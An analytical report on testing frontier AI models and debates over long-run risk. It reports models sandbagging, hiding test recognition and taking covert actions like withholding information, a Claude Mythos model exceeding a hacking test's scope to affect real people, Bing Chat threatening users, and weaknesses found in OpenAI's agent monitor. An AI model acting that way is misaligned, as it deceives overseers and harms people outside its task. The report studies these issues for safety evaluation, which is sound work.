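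So the claim of a leap was right about exploitation but unproven about discovery. Better exploitation makes known but unrepaired flaws more dangerous, and defenders can respond by installing repairs faster. Better discovery would also expose flaws that nobody knew about, for which no repair exists yet. The "seven months ahead" figure also puts a rough limit on how long a restriction can help. If the trend had continued, other models would have caught up by about November.

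A company can attract attention by calling its own model too dangerous to sell, but Anthropic also gave up revenue by restricting the model, which makes its claim more credible than if it had given up nothing. It gave up less than it first appeared, because in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Since Anthropic had incentives both for and against exaggerating the danger, Epoch AI's separate verdicts on finding and exploiting flaws are more useful than guesses about Anthropic's sincerity.

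Anthropic's claims about Mythos and productivity were harder to review than claims about hacking, because they came from a survey of its own staff. Outsiders can examine a hacking claim by looking at what the model broke, but they can examine almost nothing in a productivity survey without seeing its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic say so if it had put little effort into the survey, or leave such surveys out in future.

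### Whether companies act on outside findings

A sound outside test protects people only if the company acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

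That does not mean that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly to the finding, so a quiet repair would not count. Companies may also have judged some findings mistaken, or fixed the problem in the next model for other reasons. The strict definition still suits the question well enough, because if a company repairs a flaw and tells nobody, customers can't know that it is safe to rely on the repair. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the proposal for levels of access and has argued for stronger oversight.

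An example from October shows how a response to findings can be incomplete. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. Governments rarely make up for incomplete responses. The Belfer Center found that 40 of 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one led to binding action. It recommends formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those for food, medicines and transport.

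Companies have recently promised outsiders more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September, discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. METR's assessment illustrates the difference between access and evidence. METR had excellent access, but most of what it learned reached the public as a verdict. Access becomes evidence for other people only when the evaluator can say what it asked for, received and found, and what the company removed.

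*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired at the deadline may begin work before anyone has settled what to check. The commitments are voluntary. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the United States created a separate board to oversee those auditors in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Until AI auditing has similar oversight, readers of the first audits will need to know who chose the auditor and who could edit the report.

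## Testing claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

AI companies already claim that their models cannot do certain dangerous things, and auditors will have to judge those claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

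A single success would refute the claim about new weapons. Failures make it less likely that the model has the ability, but no number of them can prove that it doesn't. How much they lower the likelihood depends on what else could have caused the failures.

### What a failure can hide

A model may fail a test for a dangerous ability because the tester didn't try hard enough to draw the ability out. In 2024 Google's Project Naptime reran hacking tests that Meta had published, with basic techniques for improving the models' performance. The score on one class of tests rose from 5% to 100%, so the original score was far below what models could do.

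Even good elicitation uses only the tools available at the time of the test. Over the months that users have a model, they write better harnesses and share prompts that work. If they can download the model, they can also train it further, and the developer can't take it back. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs a safety margin, so that it still holds if elicitation improves by a stated amount.

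Developers can get a safety margin by testing something easier than the dangerous task. If a well-equipped model can't complete one essential step even with instructions, it is unlikely to manage the whole task alone. Once models start to complete that step, the developer knows it needs a harder test, before any model can do the whole task.

Testers often have little time. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks and ten business days of access, and said it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, because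 it had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and focus on poor measures of success. This judgment is reasonable, but it depends on METR's view of how much those weaknesses matter in a long project, and the 38 tasks did not measure that.

### What sixty failures rule out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 60 times out of 60. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

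(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*, the same bound that applies to the error rate after a perfect score. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 failures the bound is about 5%, so the model might still succeed as often as once in 20 attempts.

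A 5% success rate may be far too high if an attacker can try repeatedly and can tell when an attempt has worked, because 60 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate has to be below about 0.085%. A tester would need to see about 3,500 failures in a row to show that.

The bound also depends on the attempts being independent, and they often aren't. If the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six tasks, the model may have failed all ten tries at a task for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. In the extreme case, the tester has six independent results instead of 60, and the upper bound rises from 5% to 39%. A fault that affects every task is worse. If the harness lacks a necessary tool, or a safeguard makes the model refuse, further attempts will also fail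 without adding information about the ability.

The attempts must also resemble the situations that people are worried about. Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth. Checking those transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it, because it was in a separate set that Anthropic had overlooked, in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed that set while gathering material for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

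### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. It may deliberately perform worse than it could (sandbagging). Either can affect every attempt in a test at once, which makes the bound of 3/*n* unreliable.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects figures on how often models recognise that they are being tested. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer, it found unspoken signs of recognition 6.5% of the time. Another method, which translates internal activity into words, found such signs 16% of the time. These figures come from different methods, so they don't show a trend, but they suggest that testers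 who read only a model's written reasoning will miss most cases.

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI checked this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measuring how often it took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised could therefore have missed nearly half of its covert actions. The experiment covered only o3, an older model, and measured its behaviour rather than its abilities.

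Published figures for newer models show how often recognising a test influences a model's choices, but not in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an AI judge score transcripts from its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test and asks for clarification could count the same as one that hides a skill. The 43% figure is a good reason to distrust a result that finds no dangerous ability, but evaluators can't use it to correct that result.

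There is less evidence about sandbagging. Apollo Research lists it among the behaviours that researchers have observed in leading models since late 2024, but doesn't report how often it happens. Its frequency would be hard to measure, because a model that sandbags successfully looks like a model that lacks the ability.

Models' ability to recognise tests can also make it unclear whether a newer model is safer. In a hacking test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after five independent runs would have had about a 31% chance of missing the problem. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious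 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested.

### How much a passed test should reassure

A model passes a test for a dangerous ability if the test doesn't find the ability. To see how much a pass lowers the probability that a model has the ability, suppose 100 of 1,000 models have it. The probability before the test, called the prior, is then 10%. If the test gives a false alarm for 5% of the 900 harmless models, 855 of them pass. If it catches 70% of the dangerous ones, 30 of those also pass, so 30 of the 885 models that pass are dangerous, or 3.4%. If it catches only 30% of the dangerous models, 70 of them pass, and the figure is 70 out of 925, or 7.6%.

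In general, with prior π, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

P(ability | pass) = π(1 − *d*)/[π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)].

| Probability before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 70% | After a pass, if the test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 12% | 24% |

An alarm is much more informative than a pass. If the probability that the model has the dangerous ability starts at 10%, an alarm from the better test raises it to 61%, and even one from the weaker test raises it to 40%. A weak test can therefore be worth running for its alarms, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

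Sandbagging lowers the detection rate. If dangerous models hid the ability half the time, a test that would otherwise catch 70% of them would catch 35%, and a pass would leave the probability that the model has the ability at 7.1% instead of 3.4%. Passing a second, independent test that also catches 70% would reduce the 3.4% to about 1.1%. But if the second test misses the same models as the first, it adds almost no reassurance, so adding a different kind of test is usually better than repeating the same one.

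All this requires knowing the detection rate, which testers can't learn from models whose abilities are unknown. They could instead have colleagues give some models a harmless hidden skill, mix them with models that lack it, and count how many of the models with the skill they identify. This might overestimate the rate, since a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to find than one nobody knows about.

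### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic also relies on a negative claim when it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

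Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. It had previously rated this risk as very low, but incidents during hacking tests made the company less certain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and its training to make models behave as intended contributed much less to this judgment.

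They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 was over the sensitivity of the alignment tests. It thought the tests might have been weaker because the model recognized them.

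Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so its agreement adds no new test results, and its criticisms deserve more weight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but the published version had no redactions and only minor changes, none of which affected the conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accurately summarizes the review in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". However, the verdict of low risk covers only models that existed in July, while the questions about methods also apply to later ones.

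### Why an argument from inability expires

A model can cause a catastrophe of this kind only if it is able to, tries to and isn't stopped. The probability is therefore

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if it tries).

Hypothetically, if there is a 5% chance that a model can cause the harm, a 20% chance that a model that can cause it would try, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it, the risk is 0.5%. If a later model can certainly cause the harm and nothing else changes, the risk is 10%, or 20 times as high. An argument that relies mainly on inability is vulnerable to this increase because developers are working to make models more capable.

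Later models can quickly gain a dangerous ability that current ones lack. Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert four weeks and the best model can complete one-week projects. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's November figures, later models will reach four weeks in about seven months. The real date could be much later, because METR's horizons mostly describe software tasks with checkable answers. Even so, a claim of inability should include a date for retesting.

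Over the past year, it has become harder to support claims that Anthropic's models lack dangerous abilities by pointing to tests they fail. In October 2025, METR was partly reassured by the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 report, models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the claim that they could not automate research then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

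In November, METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based on strong performance in one task and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview.

Developers can instead argue that safeguards would stop a capable model or a malicious user. This argument can still hold as models become more capable, but it requires evidence that the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk when it discovered the gap. A safeguard can fail unnoticed for a long time while people rely on it, so testers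 need to attack safeguards as persistently as they test models.

Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals, much like the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe. The evaluators would also get versions of the model with fewer safeguards and a way to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of bad behaviour increased. Apollo Research argues that if a company uses such tools in its own tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent ones.

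Apollo Research does this kind of testing and would benefit from the access, but Anthropic's figures support its argument, because Mythos Preview's internal activity showed recognition of being tested far more often than its words did. However, suppressing an internal signal may affect more than recognition. If a model then behaves worse, part of the change may come from the interference, so testers would have to suppress unrelated signals as a comparison. A search of a model's internals also cannot prove that an ability is absent, because it finds only what the tools can detect.

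METR (2026) proposes periodically assessing the risk from a whole company instead of assessing one model at each release. These reviews would cover the company's internal models, monitoring and security, and evaluators would not have to finish in the ten days before a launch. METR found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress is easy to check, so the abilities of internal models matter. But a company may build a much more capable model between reviews, so a large jump in ability would have to trigger an extra one.

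### Stating the risk that remains

Companies can fairly reply that no test can prove the absence of an ability. Requiring such proof before release would block every model, including harmless ones. On this view, the standard has to be a stated residual risk, meaning the probability of harm that remains after tests and safeguards. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, describing the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The European Union's code of practice similarly requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

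The reply is right about proof, but a phrase like "very low" is hard to check or act on. When Anthropic changed its rating from very low to low, readers could not tell whether its estimate had doubled or risen tenfold. A number would be clearer, though readers could take it as more precise than the evidence justifies, because the prior is partly a guess.

Companies can reduce this problem by publishing the parts of the estimate separately: what the model failed to do and under which conditions, how often the tests catch a model that has the ability, how much better elicitation could get before the conclusion fails, and when the claim expires. Readers can then apply their own prior. If a model passes a test that catches 70% of dangerous models, a reader who saw a 1% chance that it was dangerous should lower that to 0.3%, and one who started at 30% should drop to 12%. They still disagree, but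 they can see that the disagreement comes from their priors.

For some risks, even the detection rate will be a guess. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests of good behaviour that companies report. An honest estimate of that risk would be a wide range. Companies can be more precise about a narrow hacking skill, because a computer can check each attempt and testers can run thousands of them.

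## Objections that waiting for evidence understates long-run risks

Even a good estimate of the risk from one model leaves out the risk from later models, and these are what people who hold the long-run risk view worry about most. They argue that clear evidence of danger will come too late, that tests of current models reveal little about future ones, that the available evidence is skewed, and that some mistakes can't be undone.

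The fullest reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform society over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies.

### Evidence comes too late

The argument has two premises:

1. Preparing for a severe danger takes time.
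2. AI may improve so fast that clear evidence of the danger appears only when too little time is left.

If both are true, a government that waits for clear evidence may be unable to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this as one side of an "evidence dilemma", the other being that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The 2025 edition of their report, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes, warned that sudden leaps in ability could make mitigation impossible. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not resolve the dilemma.

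In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) But it concedes that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore prepares for some risks now and defers others until it knows more about the abilities AI would need to pose them.

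In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) doubts that people will ever agree that the time to act has come. He cites a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did not react, and students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

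Yudkowsky thinks no clear alarm will warn people that AGI is near, because they can always explain away a sign of progress. When a computer beats the champion at a board game, some people conclude that AI is advancing and others that the game was easier than it looked. Insiders can also fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

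One reader of the essay illustrated the argument with a 20-sided die. If you roll until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is 1/(1/20) = 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the 1 appears. If the decisive breakthrough in AI arrives like that, nobody will see it coming. But many AI abilities have improved along fairly steady trends. If the time horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* months, it will reach a dangerous level *H* after

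*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months.

If models' time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months and a forty-year career in about 39. Making the danger threshold forty times as high delays the date by only 19 months, so a trend can give useful warning even if people disagree about where the danger begins. But the trend gives no date if the danger doesn't correspond to any particular task length. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) considers it unclear which time horizon would mean that AI can fully automate coding, or whether any finite one would.

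Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to supply evidence long before anyone trusts AI with decisions that could cause a catastrophe. They think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, and that its use spreads slowly. Electricity took nearly 40 years from the first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

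This is a good reply for harms that require many users. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, and an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop attackers with defences outside the model, such as email filters and screening of purchases that could help someone build a biological weapon. Those defences also take time to build, so the case for preparing early still applies to misuse and to AI that speeds up AI research.

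Yudkowsky's prediction that people would keep disagreeing has held so far. But people can agree on when to act without agreeing that the danger has arrived. Another reader of the essay pointed out that we obey fire alarms partly because we have practised since childhood. That suggests choosing a trigger in advance, even an imperfect one, and rehearsing the response.

### Tests of present models say little about later ones

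A test covers one model in one setup. Developers will build models with abilities that current ones lack, and some of those abilities may appear suddenly. If a danger depends on such an ability, tests can't detect the danger until some model has the ability, so the absence of danger in today's tests is weak evidence that next year's models will be safe.

Casper and colleagues compare waiting for evidence to the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Yudkowsky argues that people judge what is possible by the tools they have. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

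These are good reasons not to infer safety from an absence of failures, but past tests can still help predict ability. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 came within about one doubling of the horizon of a working week that news outlets reported from the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues. An error of one doubling is small for a forecast based on much weaker models, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

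### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts of the effects of these abilities have been less accurate. The most detailed is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year, meaning it is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

The AI 2027 scenario was faster than most of the team that wrote it expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) was 2028. Other members' medians ran into the early 2030s.

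*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July. They also report results from the AI 2025 forecasting survey, in which people predicted that year's progress.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
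| AI 2027 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI 2027 | A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI, in October 2025 | Too fast |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| AI 2025 survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| AI 2025 survey | Combined revenue of leading AI companies | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
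| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November, on new tasks | Too slow |

The wait could be short even if progress is behind the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 75% of that pace, it would begin after 28 months, in August 2027, and end after 44, in December 2028. A constant pace is a crude assumption, and in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay.

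The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group again moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

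The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

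All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity. METR's heavily redacted report influenced the new forecast more than anything else did. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share sale, and calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises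 of the AI boom.

Faster automation of AI research may not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an explosion, which would require AI's self-improvement to keep accelerating even with fixed computing power. Anthropic's speed-up so far rules out the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson considers both an explosion and a slowdown plausible. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

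Others still expect a long wait, at least for large effects on society. Narayanan commented on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI was doing at each level of automation, where the highest level was still at 0%. He predicts that even if AI could do every task people can specify, people would still be needed for the work between tasks. He notes that many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, yet still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. Ramez Naam, whose comparison of benchmarks with company records also found a large gap, had argued against an imminent explosion in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

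Sceptics' forecasts are harder to grade because they often come without dates. Narayanan and Kapoor made two fairly specific ones in 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second is hard to test as worded. They discount experiments in which people give up small sums for charity, since people often do that willingly. So if an AI raised more money than human fundraisers, that would count against their belief that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it would not refute the prediction.

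They also suggested that researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas might slow progress in AI methods. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite. But they had said their main argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because it is about how quickly people put AI to use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, evidence against the thesis would have to come from rapid adoption in important work, not from impressive new models.

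Forecasters who expected rapid progress thus overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated progress in 2026, if METR is right about Anthropic. The November surprise is evidence for the objection that a clean test result for today's model can't support a claim that its successors will be safe. But forecasters have been wrong in both directions, so a precise date for a catastrophe also deserves little confidence.

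### The available evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues object to the evidence itself. Their argument runs:

1. Companies disclose evidence selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and harms that have never happened leave no record.
2. An evidence-first standard counts only the evidence that people have produced.
3. Such a standard will therefore neglect harms that are hidden, hard to measure or new.

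Casper and colleagues give Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft launched in February 2023, as an example of selective disclosure. It sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the mistake. Measurement also skews evidence, for example about social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly offensive remarks about a group, but subtler associations persist and are harder to detect. Casper and colleagues also cite a study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

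They also worry about who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

However, a skewed record can overstate a danger as well as understate it. Hiscott mentions a cynical explanation, that AI leaders warn regulators of grave, hard-to-manage risks so they can present themselves as the only people able to manage them. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are a recent case of selective disclosure, but the company gave commercial reasons for them. Readers who know that evidence is missing should be less certain, but they can't assume that the missing evidence would have been alarming.

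#### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

Casper and colleagues think the demand for more evidence can itself be a tactic. They describe how industries fought regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change by promoting research that cast doubt on the risks, then arguing that nobody knew enough to act. They also invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations that are hard to tell apart: a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter by Zoe Lofgren and colleagues against California's AI bill.

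S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay and later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also point out that the call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not disclose. A note later added to the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

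AI companies stand to gain from delay, as tobacco companies did, but the comparison is weaker on evidence. By 1965 people had smoked for generations, and researchers had compared death rates among smokers and non-smokers. The tobacco industry was denying a harm that had already killed a great many people. Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so there is no comparable body of findings to deny. A company that dislikes regulation will also ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous, so the request is little evidence either way. The famous cases of delay are ones in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair comparison would also include false alarms, when the industry was right to ask for more evidence.

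Damage to the ozone layer is a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which led people to look for it. But those scientists could test the underlying chemistry in a laboratory and measure the ozone itself. No theory of how an AI might escape human control has had comparable tests, although researchers have observed some possible precursors, such as deception by leading models. The ozone case is therefore a good argument for searching early and making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for restricting what they may build.

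#### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. The paper proposes 15 goals of this kind.

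| Purpose | Policy goals |
|---|---|
| Give governments their own expertise | AI governance institutes |
| Make developers document their most advanced systems | Registration; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks to society; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Make the documents count | Redacted versions for the public and full ones for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
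| Reveal problems in use | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these, and Britain and the United States one each. The emphasis on documents responds to a perverse incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's warning in court. If the law requires the documents and outsiders read them, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

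Casper and colleagues answer two criticisms. The first is that the rules are a burden. They reply that process rules are far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements. The second criticism is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers. The second reply is convincing. The first is more convincing for registration, which is mostly paperwork, than for independent risk assessments, which need skilled staff and deep access to the model.

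Most of this objection holds, but mainly as an argument for disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that transparency helps whichever view of AI is right, and more transparency was also part of the call for evidence-based policy. The remaining disagreement is over whether to restrict AI before anyone has observed the harm.

### Some harms cannot be undone

Trial and error works when people survive the error and can correct it. A company can withdraw a bad chatbot, but it can't take back a stolen model, and nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The first observed case of such a harm comes too late to learn from, so people have to act on some other kind of evidence.

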